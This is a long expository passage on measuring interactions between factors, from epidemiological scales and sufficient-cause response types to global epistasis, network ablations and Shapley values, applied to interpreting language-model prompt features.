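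Katsoulis and colleagues extend RERI to three or more factors. Their three-way RERI is the Möbius coefficient of the risks divided by the reference risk. They studied how a poor diet, obesity and smoking together affected the death rate among 15,903 Greek women. The three pairwise RERIs, each measured without the third factor, were slightly negative (−0.30, −0.23 and −0.25), but the three-way term was +1.98. An analyst who had tested the factors only in pairs would have expected all three together to be less harmful than the sum of their separate effects, but they were estimated to be more harmful. The evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval of the three-way term runs from 0.00 to 3.96.

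### Why the effects cannot be both additive and multiplicative

Additive effects mean that RR11 = RR10 + RR01 − 1. Multiplicative effects mean that RR11 = RR10 × RR01. If both hold, the right-hand sides are equal, and moving everything to one side gives

RR10 × RR01 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 = (RR10 − 1)(RR01 − 1) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so at least one of the two risk ratios must be 1, which means the corresponding exposure has no effect. Two exposures that each change the risk must therefore interact on at least one of these two scales. VanderWeele and Knol point out that reporting that two exposures interact on some scale, without specifying which, amounts to reporting only that both have an effect.

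The product (RR10 − 1)(RR01 − 1) is also the multiplicative expectation minus the additive one, in units of the baseline risk. When both exposures are harmful, the product is positive, so the multiplicative expectation is higher. In the data from Hilt and colleagues, additivity predicts 15 cases per 1,000 exposed smokers and multiplicativity predicts 58. The actual figure is 45, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. When one exposure is harmful and the other protective, the product is negative and the multiplicative expectation is lower.

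Another well-known set of asbestos data, from Hammond and colleagues, gives a different result on the multiplicative scale. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, report lung cancer deaths per 100,000 workers of 11.3 with neither exposure, 54.6 with asbestos, 121.0 with smoking and 601.9 with both. If the effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 585, so a logistic regression shows no interaction (P = 0.96). But a model of the risks themselves shows 438 deaths per 100,000 beyond the additive expectation (95% confidence interval 214 to 661). Thompson and Zhao rebuilt the individual records from published rates and an assumed smoking rate of 28%, so the statistical tests are approximate. Even so, the combined effect is far more than additive in both data sets, but consistent with multiplicativity only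 in this one.

### The argument over additive and multiplicative scales

*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes how this debate began. Rothman's papers of 1974 and 1976 treated the excess over additive risks as a measure of synergy. In 1979 Blot and Day asked whether synergism and interaction are the same thing. The following year, papers by Rothman, Greenland and Walker and by Saracci distinguished questions that researchers had been mixing together: whether a regression needs a product term, how the causes work in the body, how exposures should affect public policy, and how they should affect the treatment of a patient. Saracci doubted that models as simple as the additive and multiplicative ones could closely reflect the varied biological events that lead to different diseases.

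The case for additive risks is that they help with decisions. A health authority usually wants to prevent as many cases as possible. If it removes an exposure from a group, it prevents a number of cases equal to the risk difference multiplied by the size of the group. So if it can only help some people, it should compare risk differences, and the interaction contrast is the difference between them. In the data from Hilt and colleagues, removing asbestos would prevent 35.5 cases per 1,000 smokers but only 5.6 per 1,000 non-smokers. The risk ratios for asbestos are 4.7 in smokers and 6.1 in non-smokers, so an authority that compared ratios would choose the wrong group. The argument assumes that costs are proportional to the number of cases, a condition that Pearce and Greenland state.

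One argument for ratios is that they may be more stable across populations. If an exposure doubles the risk in every population, a researcher can apply a result from one population to another, even though the number of extra cases differs. Some reviews of meta-analyses have found that ratios vary less between studies than risk differences do. VanderWeele and Knol are cautious about this evidence because a test for variation may have less statistical power on a ratio scale.

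Another argument for the log-odds scale is that logistic regression, which uses it, never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. Models of the risks themselves can, and software often fails to fit them when they include other variables such as age. These are good reasons to fit a logistic model, but an analyst can compute the additive contrast from its predictions, so they don't justify reporting interactions only on the log-odds scale.

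Some textbooks say that ratios are better for judging causation. VanderWeele and Knol trace this view to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues. In relative terms, smoking was strongly linked to lung cancer but not to other diseases, while in absolute terms its links to lung cancer and to the other diseases looked similar. Researchers at the time saw such specificity as a sign of causation. Poole later replied that the more helpful measure depends on the setting.

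The arguments from decisions and from stability are compatible. Someone can expect a risk ratio to be stable and still use risk differences to decide whom to help. Even without a multiplicative interaction, an effect can differ between groups in ways that matter in practice. For example, people with the factor V Leiden gene variant have about seven times the usual risk of a blood clot in a vein. Contraceptive pills multiply the risk by roughly the same factor in carriers and non-carriers, so they cause about seven times as many extra clots per carrier as per non-carrier.

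The claim that additivity is the right scale for *biological* interaction is weaker. Thompson and Zhao defend it by citing a consensus in STROBE, a set of guidelines for reporting epidemiological studies, but the passage they quote concerns public health and clinical decisions. VanderWeele and Knol, like Pearce and Greenland, hold that we can infer little about what happens in the body from patterns of risk.

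VanderWeele and Knol advise researchers to report both scales and to use the same reference group for every ratio. If a paper gives only the risk ratios for asbestos in smokers (4.7) and in non-smokers (6.1), readers cannot tell that exposed smokers have the highest risk, or whether the risks are more than additive. But most researchers report only the scale their software uses by default. In a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed interaction but only one gave an additive measure.

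### One model output on four scales

For language models, the main choices of scale are the log-odds of an answer, its log probability, its probability, and accuracy. Suppose the two possible answers are yes and no, and each of two prompt features adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of a yes, whether or not the other is present. The features then do not interact on the log-odds scale. The table gives the probability of a yes and the contrast on three scales for two starting points.

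| Neither | One feature | Both | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in log-probability | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.49 | +0.285 |
| 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.280 |

On the probability scale, the features look strongly synergistic in one prompt and strongly redundant in the other, though they have the same effect on the log-odds in both. This happens because the curve that turns log-odds into probability is S-shaped. Below 50% it gets steeper, so each further step of 2 in log-odds raises the probability by more than the last, and above 50% it flattens out. From a base probability of 0.119, the steepening and flattening cancel exactly. The probabilities are 0.119 with neither feature, 0.500 with one and 0.881 with both, so the contrast is zero on both scales although both features have an effect. The proof about additive and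 multiplicative risks therefore does not carry over to log-odds.

Log-probability rises more and more slowly as log-odds increase, so two features that each help an answer and are additive in log-odds always have a negative contrast in log-probability. In the prompt that starts at 0.02, the contrast is −0.49 whether the analyst scores the log-probability of "yes" or of "no". Because the features make "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, an analyst who scores "yes" would conclude that they partly overlap, while one who scores "no" would conclude that they reinforce each other. With log-odds, swapping the answers reverses the signs of both the effects and the contrast, so the conclusion stays the same.

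If the model always gives its most probable answer, accuracy reduces the output to right or wrong. Suppose yes is correct. The prompt that starts at 0.02 gives a wrong answer with neither feature or only one, and a right answer with both, which looks like a perfect conjunction. In a prompt that starts at 0.4, either feature alone makes the answer right, which looks like perfect redundancy. The effects on the log-odds are additive in both cases. If each feature had added 1.9 to the log-odds instead of 2, the prompt that starts at 0.02 would have given a wrong answer in all four combinations, and both features would have seemed to have no effect.

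Averaging over prompts can hide these distortions. In a test set where half the prompts start at 0.02 and half at 0.5, the average probability of a yes is 26% with neither feature, 51% with one and 75% with both. The contrast is only +0.003, so the features look additive in probability, although the contrast on each prompt is about 0.28 in size, positive for half of them and negative for the rest. The log-odds of these averages also understate the effect of each feature, rising by about 1.1 per feature instead of the 2 it adds on each prompt.

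### More than two possible answers

A language model usually chooses among many tokens. It computes a raw score z for each one and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(k) = e^z(k) / the sum of e^z(m) over all tokens m

Programmers also call the raw scores logits, but with more than two tokens they are not log-odds. A raw score by itself has no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

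With more than two answers, interactions can appear even in the log-odds. Suppose answers A, B and C to a question start with equal scores. One hint lowers B's score by 4, another lowers C's by 4, and neither changes the other's effect on any raw score. The probability of A is 33% with no hint, 50% with either hint and 96% with both, and the interaction contrast in its log-odds is +2.65. The hints interact because the three probabilities must sum to 100%, so making one wrong answer unlikely raises A's probability less while the other is still likely. This result is therefore not evidence that the model combined the hints in any special way.

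The logarithm of p(A)/p(B) avoids this problem. It equals z(A) − z(B), because the sum in the denominator cancels, so it is additive whenever the raw scores are. In the example, adding the hint against B raises it by 4, whether or not the other hint is present. An analyst who finds an interaction in the overall log-odds can therefore compare the answer with each rival separately. If the interaction remains, competition between the rivals does not fully explain it.

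### Interactions that a new scale can remove

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which two variables multiply each other's effect on an outcome. With the same data, the interaction is significant in a regression on the outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm.

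A transformation that preserves order, meaning one that always gives a higher output a higher value, cannot remove sign epistasis. Suppose feature A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present. After any such transformation, A still raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other, but additivity requires A to change it by the same amount in both. The same reasoning applies when A has an effect in one case and exactly none in the other, as in the redundancy and conjunction examples with French words and "green hand".

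For a single pair of features, every other interaction is removable. The asbestos data are an example, because each exposure raises the risk whether or not the other is present. Replacing the four risks, from smallest to largest, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 preserves their order and gives a contrast of 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. But a scale invented to fit four numbers explains nothing. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review by de González and Cox, warns that taking the cube root of an outcome may remove an interaction but would rarely make the result easier to understand, unless the outcome was a volume.

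A small change in an effect can also determine whether an interaction is removable. If the second French word raises the log-odds by 0.01 instead of 0, the interaction becomes removable, even though the words are just as redundant in practice. An analyst should therefore look at the sizes of the effects as well as their signs.

A reversal of direction matters more for decisions than a difference in size. VanderWeele and Knol describe a trial of two breast cancer treatments, one of which included tamoxifen. Patients under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor were more often free of disease after three years without tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. When a treatment helps everyone, doctors need to know who benefits most only if supplies are limited, but they should always withhold it from patients it harms. VanderWeele and Knol also give a simple test for two groups.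 The analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each group, and if one interval lies wholly above zero and the other wholly below, the reversal is significant at the 5% level. A developer could use this test to check whether an instruction that helps with short documents does harm with long ones.

When an effect is averaged over many prompts, even its direction may depend on the scale. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.7 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on another. The average probability rises from 0.26 to 0.35, but the average log-odds fall by 1.9. Rescaling preserves the sign of the effect on each prompt, but it is guaranteed to preserve the sign of the average only when all the prompts move in the same direction.

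### Global epistasis

One curve that removes the interactions among many features is much stronger evidence than a curve chosen for a single pair. Geneticists fit such curves to correct for global epistasis. They assume that the effects of mutations add up on a hidden trait φ, and that the measured outcome is F = g(φ), with the same curve g for every variant. According to *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, a curve that gets steeper makes each further beneficial mutation raise F more (increasing returns). A curve that flattens produces diminishing returns. The example with two prompt features has this structure, with the log-odds as the hidden trait.

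*MoCHI* (Faure and Lehner, 2024) describes software that fits such models to large sets of protein or RNA variants. The program gives each mutation one number and adds up the numbers for a variant's mutations to get its hidden trait. It passes this total through a curve, then rescales the result to the units of the experiment. The program fits the mutation effects and the rescaling together to the measurements, and tests the model on variants left out of the fitting.

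Sometimes the curve is known from physics. For two proteins that are either bound or unbound, the fraction bound is 1/(1 + e^(ΔG/RT)), where ΔG is the binding energy, R is a constant and T is the temperature. This is the same S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probability. A model that used this curve and added together the mutations' effects on binding energy explained 94% of the variance in new variants of the protein pair FOS and JUN. Most of the apparent interactions between those mutations therefore came from the curve.

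When nobody knows the right curve, the program estimates it from the data as a sum of simple S-shaped functions, by default twenty. Faure and Lehner tested this on data showing how often cells included each of 3,072 variants of a piece of a human gene in the finished RNA. The estimated curve levelled off near the top because most variants were included almost every time. With this curve and terms for pairs of mutations, the model explained 97% of the variance in new variants. An earlier study had found seven interactions in the same data, and all seven were among the eleven largest in the new model. A linear model without a curve did not reproduce these findings.

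One hidden trait is not always enough to explain the effects. For variants of a yeast RNA gene, a model with pairwise terms explained 51% of the variance when all effects passed through one trait and 68% when they passed through two. Prompts could also require more than one trait, since one feature may change how likely a model is to refuse while another changes which answer it gives if it complies.

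In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai make a more basic objection. They argue that a global curve can always represent specific interactions, and that specific interactions can always represent a global curve. They conclude that the question is which description is more meaningful. The first claim holds only if the curve can take any shape. For example, if three mutations have the values 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight genotypes has a different total from 0 to 7. A curve that can rise and fall can then pass through any eight measurements, including those in which the sign of a mutation's effect reverses. A curve that can only rise cannot reproduce such a reversal, so a global explanation is testable only if the researcher restricts the curve's shape in advance.

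Researchers also disagree about how much specific interaction remains beyond pairs. In their *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”*, Park, Metzger and Thornton stand by their reanalysis of 20 data sets, which found that higher-order epistasis contributed negligibly in every set.

### Comparing models with an additive baseline

A model that can represent interactions has not necessarily learned any. In 2026 the Arc Institute introduced MULTI-evolve, a method for improving proteins. Neural networks learn from measurements of single and double mutants, then predict which larger combinations of mutations will work best. The researchers contrasted the method with earlier machine-learning methods that needed tens of thousands of measurements or five to ten rounds of experiments, and credited the networks with learning how mutations interact.

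Visani, Verma and DeWitt tested that explanation in *Additive baselines furnish no evidence for epistasis learning by MULTI-evolve*. They trained a linear regression, which can only add up the effects of single mutations, on the same data. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) reports that, for variants of the enzyme APEX with five to nine mutations, the regression's predictions correlated with the neural network's at more than 0.999. The network did not predict held-out variants better than the regression did, and it did not reproduce the interactions in its own training data.

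The Arc researchers also found that predictions improved when they added double and then triple mutants to the training data, and took this as a sign that the networks were learning interactions. But adding variants also makes the training set larger, and the linear model improved in the same way. Visani and colleagues do not dispute that MULTI-evolve produced better proteins, only that learned interactions were the reason, and they do not claim that the proteins lack epistasis. One reviewer noted that the researchers had measured each combination only once, so nobody can separate interactions from measurement error.

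The commentary *Additive baselines furnish no evidence for epistasis learning by MULTI-evolve* (Brüne, 2026), which has the same title as the preprint, concludes that the model is unable to learn epistasis. This goes beyond the evidence, because a network that did not learn interactions from these data might learn them from other data. The amount of data matters. In simulations reported in Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), deep learning outperformed linear models only when the number of samples was at least 20% of the number of possible interactions.

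Anyone who claims that an explanation of a language model captures interactions needs to compare it with two baselines. The first adds up single-feature effects on the reported scale. The second also passes that sum through a fitted curve that can only rise. An explanation that beats only the first baseline may have learned the shape of the output scale. If it beats both, it has probably found interactions between particular features, provided the curve was flexible enough.

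### Choosing a scale for a question about a model

Probability is the right scale for counting outcomes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, and each of two phrases multiplies that rate by 20, whether or not the other is present. In a million conversations, there would be 100 harmful answers with neither phrase, 2,000 with either phrase alone and 40,000 with both. If their effects on probability were additive, there would be only 3,900 with both. The contrast in log-odds is close to zero, but a developer who concluded from this that the combination needed no special attention would be making the factor V Leiden mistake.

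Log-odds are a good scale for testing whether a model treats two features as separate pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule, if two test results are independent given whether the patient has a disease, each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the disease, whatever the other result is. A model that weighs such results correctly would show no interaction in log-odds but usually a large one in probability. With several possible diagnoses, the analyst should compare them in pairs, because the log-odds of one diagnosis against all the rest can show an interaction even when the model reasons perfectly.

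Log-probability is practical for long answers because the log-probability of the whole text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Any particular long text is very unlikely, so its log-probability and log-odds are almost equal, just as risk ratios and odds ratios are almost equal for a rare disease. The two scales differ for a one-word answer with a probability of 50%, and an interaction in log-probability may disappear in log-odds.

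Accuracy is appropriate when the only concern is whether users get the right answer. If the question is whether an instruction ever backfires on a given prompt, the log-odds, log-probability and probability of the answer all give the same result.

Analysts should choose the scale before they run the prompts. If two features each change an answer's probability, their effects cannot be additive in both probability and log-probability, so an analyst who chooses the scale afterwards can always report an interaction. Publishing the answer's probability for all four combinations of the features lets readers compute the interaction on whichever scale suits their question.

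## When a statistical interaction shows a joint mechanism

The size and even the sign of an interaction contrast can depend on the output scale. Epidemiologists also ask whether some people would fall ill if exposed to two causes together, but not if exposed to either one alone. The answer does not depend on a choice of scale, because each person either falls ill or does not. Nobody can observe one person under all four combinations of exposures, but the risks in a population are sometimes enough to prove that such people exist.

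### Sufficient causes and synergism

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described disease as the result of sufficient causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, but no longer do if any one is removed. One sufficient cause of lung cancer might combine smoking with a gene variant, and another might combine smoking, asbestos and old age. A person falls ill once any sufficient cause is complete. Two factors are synergistic if some sufficient cause includes both. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, note that the philosopher John Mackie had a similar model, and that minimal sufficient causes are called "prime implicants" in digital circuit theory.

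Pearce and Greenland give the example of 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. One would have developed it anyway, 9 developed it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. The two add up to 55, more than the 34 preventable cases, because the sum counts each of the 21 joint cases twice. Leave-one-out scores overstate the joint effect of "green" and "hand" for the same reason.

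### The 16 response types

Two factors can be present or absent in four combinations, and the outcome either occurs or does not in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible response types. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, list them all. In the table below, 1 means that the outcome occurs. The "Additive" column gives the interaction contrast. The last two columns drop its final term or subtract it:

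- synergy contrast = both − A only − B only
- epistatic contrast = both − A only − B only − neither

| Type | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Description | Additive | Synergy | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always occurs | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Either factor is enough | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A prevents it unless B is present | +1 | 0 | −1 |
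| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B causes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B prevents it unless A is present | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A causes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Occurs with both or neither | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Occurs only with both | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Only both together prevent it | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Occurs with exactly one | −2 | −2 | −2 |
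| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A prevents it | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B causes it unless A is present | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B prevents it | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A causes it unless B is present | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Either factor prevents it | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In six types (1, 4, 6, 11, 13 and 16), the effect of each factor is the same whether or not the other is present, and the additive contrast is zero. The other ten are interdependent, but only types 7 and 8 require a sufficient cause that contains both A and B. In these two, the outcome occurs when both factors are present but not when only one is. If the sufficient cause at work contained A but not B, it would still be complete without B, so the outcome would also occur with A alone.

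The strongest examples from prompts all fit this table. The two French words are type 2, "green hand" is type 8, and "never" and "fails" are type 7 if the outcome is a positive rating. The type depends on which answer the analyst wants to explain. If the outcome is that the model does *not* answer "beginner", "green hand" becomes type 9, and the absence of either word is a sufficient cause by itself.

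### Tests for synergism

Under a given combination of exposures, the risk is the share of people whose type produces the outcome. A contrast between risks is therefore the average of one column of the table, weighted by how common each type is. If that average is positive, the population must contain at least one type with a positive entry in the column.

A positive additive contrast could come from types 3, 5, 7, 8 or 15. In all of these except type 8, a factor prevents the outcome in some circumstances. Monotonicity is the assumption that neither factor ever prevents the outcome in anyone, which leaves only types 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16. The contrast then equals the share of type 8 minus the share of type 2, so a positive value proves that type 8 exists.

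Monotonicity is a strong assumption, and data on risks cannot confirm it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* describes it as plausible for smoking and lung cancer but not for alcohol and stroke, because alcohol may protect some people and harm others. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, derived tests based on sufficient causes, and their later work showed that a positive synergy contrast is enough to show a joint mechanism without assuming monotonicity. Only types 7 and 8 have a positive entry in the synergy contrast column. VanderWeele then added a stricter test that only type 8 passes. It tests for what he called epistatic interaction, in which each factor has no effect unless the other is present, as with Bateson's masking.

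| Test | Equivalent in RERI | If neither factor ever prevents the outcome | If at least one factor never does | With no such assumption | Smoking and asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 > 0 | RERI > 0 | type 8 exists | no conclusion | no conclusion | +0.0299 |
| p11 − p10 − p01 > 0 | RERI > 1 | type 8 exists | type 8 exists | type 7 or 8 exists | +0.0288 |
| p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 > 0 | RERI > 2 | type 8 exists | type 8 exists | type 8 exists | +0.0277 |

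The lung cancer risks from Hilt and colleagues pass all three tests. The contrast is also a lower bound on how common the type is, so at least 28 in 1,000 people would develop lung cancer if exposed to both smoking and asbestos but not otherwise. That is about three fifths of the 45 cases per 1,000 among smokers exposed to asbestos. The three tests give similar results because lung cancer is rare in people with neither exposure. The choice of test matters much more when the baseline risk is high.

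Infections provide another example. Rotavirus alone multiplied the risk of diarrhoea by 2.63, the parasite *Giardia* alone by 1.13, and both together by 10.72. The RERI is 7.96, and its whole 95% confidence interval (3.13 to 18.92) lies above 2.

All these results assume that neither exposure is confounded, meaning that people with different exposures are comparable, at least after adjustment for measured characteristics such as age. If smokers who worked with asbestos also smoked more than other smokers, some of their excess risk would come from the extra cigarettes.

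A population that fails the tests may still contain synergism. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one of type 2 and one of type 8. Their average risk is 0 with neither exposure, 50% with either one alone and 100% with both, so the risks are additive. Two people of types 4 and 6, with no synergism, would have the same average risks.

With three factors, a positive three-way contrast is not enough to show a joint mechanism, even under monotonicity. VanderWeele and Richardson proved that the contrast must also exceed the smallest of the three separate effects. Their example is a study of bladder cancer, smoking and two gene variants. Relative to non-smokers with neither variant, the odds ratio was 2.8 for smoking alone, 1.1 for each variant alone, 3.4 and 2.6 for smoking with one variant, 1.3 for both variants without smoking, and 6.3 for all three. The three-way contrast is about 3.0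 and the smallest separate effect is 0.1, so the estimates pass this test if no factor ever protects anyone. Without that assumption, 6.3 would have to exceed 3.4 + 2.6 + 1.3 = 7.3, which it does not. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 20.3 for the 6.3.

### Different mechanisms with the same risks

Even the epistatic test does not show that two factors physically interact in the body or that either changes how the other works. *A Tutorial on Interaction* explains this with an example in the style of Siemiatycki and Thomas, who raised the objection in 1981. A disease develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One factor raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, the other raises the probability of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The risk is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first,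 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The epistatic contrast is +0.02 percentage points, so some people must fall ill only if exposed to both factors, even though the factors act separately.

Thompson suggested in 1991 that if factors don't interact biologically, their risks should multiply when they act on different stages of a disease and add when a single event is enough to cause it. But we can't infer the biology from the risks. Additive risks could also come from a two-stage disease in which the factors hinder each other, and multiplicative risks could come from a single-event disease in which they help each other.

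The factors need not be present at the same time. Pearce and Greenland describe someone who smokes at 18 to 20, works with asbestos at 45 to 65, and develops a cancer that required both. VanderWeele and Richardson describe two gene variants that each stop the body from making a protein. If either protein alone is enough to block a trait, the trait appears only in people with both variants. This is a type 8 response, even though the proteins are missing and so can't physically interact. Because of cases like these, some epidemiologists want to abandon the term "biological interaction". *A Tutorial on Interaction* suggests "mechanistic interaction" instead, or "sufficient cause interaction" for readers who find "mechanistic" too strong.

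Toxicologists have a different objection, about the additive baseline. Howard and Webster describe a thought experiment that involves splitting a dose of one poison in two and treating the halves as separate exposures. If the response curve gets steeper, the full dose does more than twice the harm of half a dose, so the poison appears synergistic with itself. Toxicologists regard this as absurd. For substances that act similarly, they instead add the doses, adjusted for potency, and read the expected effect from the curve.

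An analyst could try the same thing with a prompt by using two copies of one instruction as A and B. If the contrast is as large for the copies as for two different instructions, the shape of the output curve may explain both.

### Interaction and effect modification

Interaction, in the strict sense, is about what would happen if someone intervened on both factors, while effect modification is about how the effect of one intervention differs between groups. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a drug works better in people with red hair. Doctors can use that to decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair red would not make the drug work better. Hair colour may just be a sign of a gene that affects how well the drug works.

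*A Tutorial on Interaction* explains that studying effect modification requires addressing confounding only for the treatment, while studying interaction requires addressing it for both factors. Tests for synergism also require addressing it for both. Terminology varies, and Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, use "interaction" and "effect modification" largely interchangeably, so readers have to check which interventions a study considers.

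When an analyst masks two words in every combination, the analyst controls both interventions, so the contrast measures interaction. But suppose a developer adds an instruction to a thousand prompts and finds that it helps more with long documents. This is effect modification by length, because the developer varied only the instruction. The long documents may mostly be contracts, and if so, shortening them would not change how well the instruction works. The developer can still use the result to decide where to add the instruction, as long as future documents are similar.

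### Response types of a single prompt

If a program always picks the model's most probable answer, the analyst can find a prompt's response type by running the prompt four times, once with each combination of the two features present or absent. The analyst doesn't need to assume monotonicity or run a statistical test. With a thousand prompts, the analyst can count how many are of each type.

When the program samples its answers at random, even the exact probabilities may not determine the types. In the earlier prompt, each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds of a yes, starting from a probability of 0.020. The epistatic contrast is 0.527 − 0.131 − 0.131 − 0.020 = +0.245, so the prompt passes the strictest test even though the two features contribute separately to the log-odds.

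To see what the test has detected, suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is below the probability of a yes. If the draw is 0.3, the answer is yes only when both features are present, which is type 8. If the draw is 0.1, either feature is enough, which is type 2. With this procedure, 39.6% of draws are type 8 and 11.1% are type 2, and the difference, 0.285, is the additive contrast. In the version of the prompt that starts at 0.5, 10% of draws are still type 8, but the prompt fails all three tests.

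These types depend on the sampling procedure as much as on the model. A program that drew a new number for each prompt would produce the same probabilities, but no single draw would determine all four answers. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) discusses VanderWeele and Robins's version of the sufficient-cause model, in which each sufficient cause has a random variable that determines whether it is sufficient on a given occasion. This describes sampling more naturally than fixed types do, but the random variables need not correspond to anything inside the network.

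Several sets of sufficient causes can remain possible even when the answer is known for every combination of factors. VanderWeele and Richardson give a pattern in which the outcome occurs with exactly one of factors 2 and 3, whatever the state of factor 1, and also with all three factors. The outcome with all three could be explained by a sufficient cause made up of factors 1 and 2, or by one made up of factors 1 and 3. Both explanations fit all eight combinations, so for a prompt with this pattern, further masking of the three features could not show whether feature 1 works with feature 2 or feature 3.

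The same response type can come from different computations. A model might answer "beginner" only when both "green" and "hand" are present because some part of it detects the idiom, or because each word adds weak evidence and only the two together reach the threshold for that answer. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which explanation is right.

### Removing parts of the network

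Researchers can make the same four-way comparison inside a model by ablating, or switching off, its components. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, did this with rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. One of their models was DNABERT-2, which predicts hidden parts of DNA sequences. They measured damage as the rise in the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse.

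Removing one row raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum. Anyone who tested the rows one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. The size of the interaction depends on how strong the intervention is. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two reductions, halving both rows would produce a quarter of it, or about 0.50, but the measured interaction was 0.05.

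The researchers also removed many combinations of rows from a set of ten and tried to predict the effects of removing new combinations. An additive model explained 58% of the variance, and adding pairwise terms raised this to 79%. The largest of the 45 pairwise terms was for the same two rows.

In the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, removing row 161 of one layer raised the loss by 287% and removing row 749 of the same layer raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. If severe damage is the outcome, this is type 14, in which one cause produces the outcome unless the other is present. A failure to restore the weights between tests could produce the same numbers, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical results. A third row in that layer interacted positively with row 749 and negatively with row 161. The researchers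 did not propose a mechanism because they had not traced how the activity of one row affects the other.

Components can also take over from one another. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that certain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they ablated these "name mover" heads, other heads that normally contribute little to the answer began to copy the name instead. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar self-repair between whole attention layers in a larger model.

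If removing either set of heads does little harm but removing both ruins the answer, one set may be a backup for the other, or both may always contribute to the answer. The response type is the same in either case. Wang and colleagues could tell that the second set was a backup because its activity changed when they removed the first. They could not have learned this from the model's answers under the four ablations.

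## Shapley interaction indices and what separates them

The interaction between two features of a prompt can depend on which other features are present. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has a separate interaction contrast for each of the 262,144 ways to mask the other 18. An interaction index reduces these contrasts to one number per pair. Most indices used in machine learning extend the Shapley value, which comes from the study of how to divide a group's earnings among its members.

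### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who earn money together should divide it. In a prompt, the features take the place of the people, and the amount to divide is the change in output between the fully masked prompt and the full one. Imagine restoring the masked features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output at the moment it returns, over all possible orders:

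φ(i) = the sum of [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, t)] over all sets T that do not contain i

Here n is the number of features, t is the number of features in T, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply this to FinBERT, a small language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94, and a neutral sentence about a financial statement scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

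Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output on the full prompt minus the output on the fully masked one.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every context get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if one output is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

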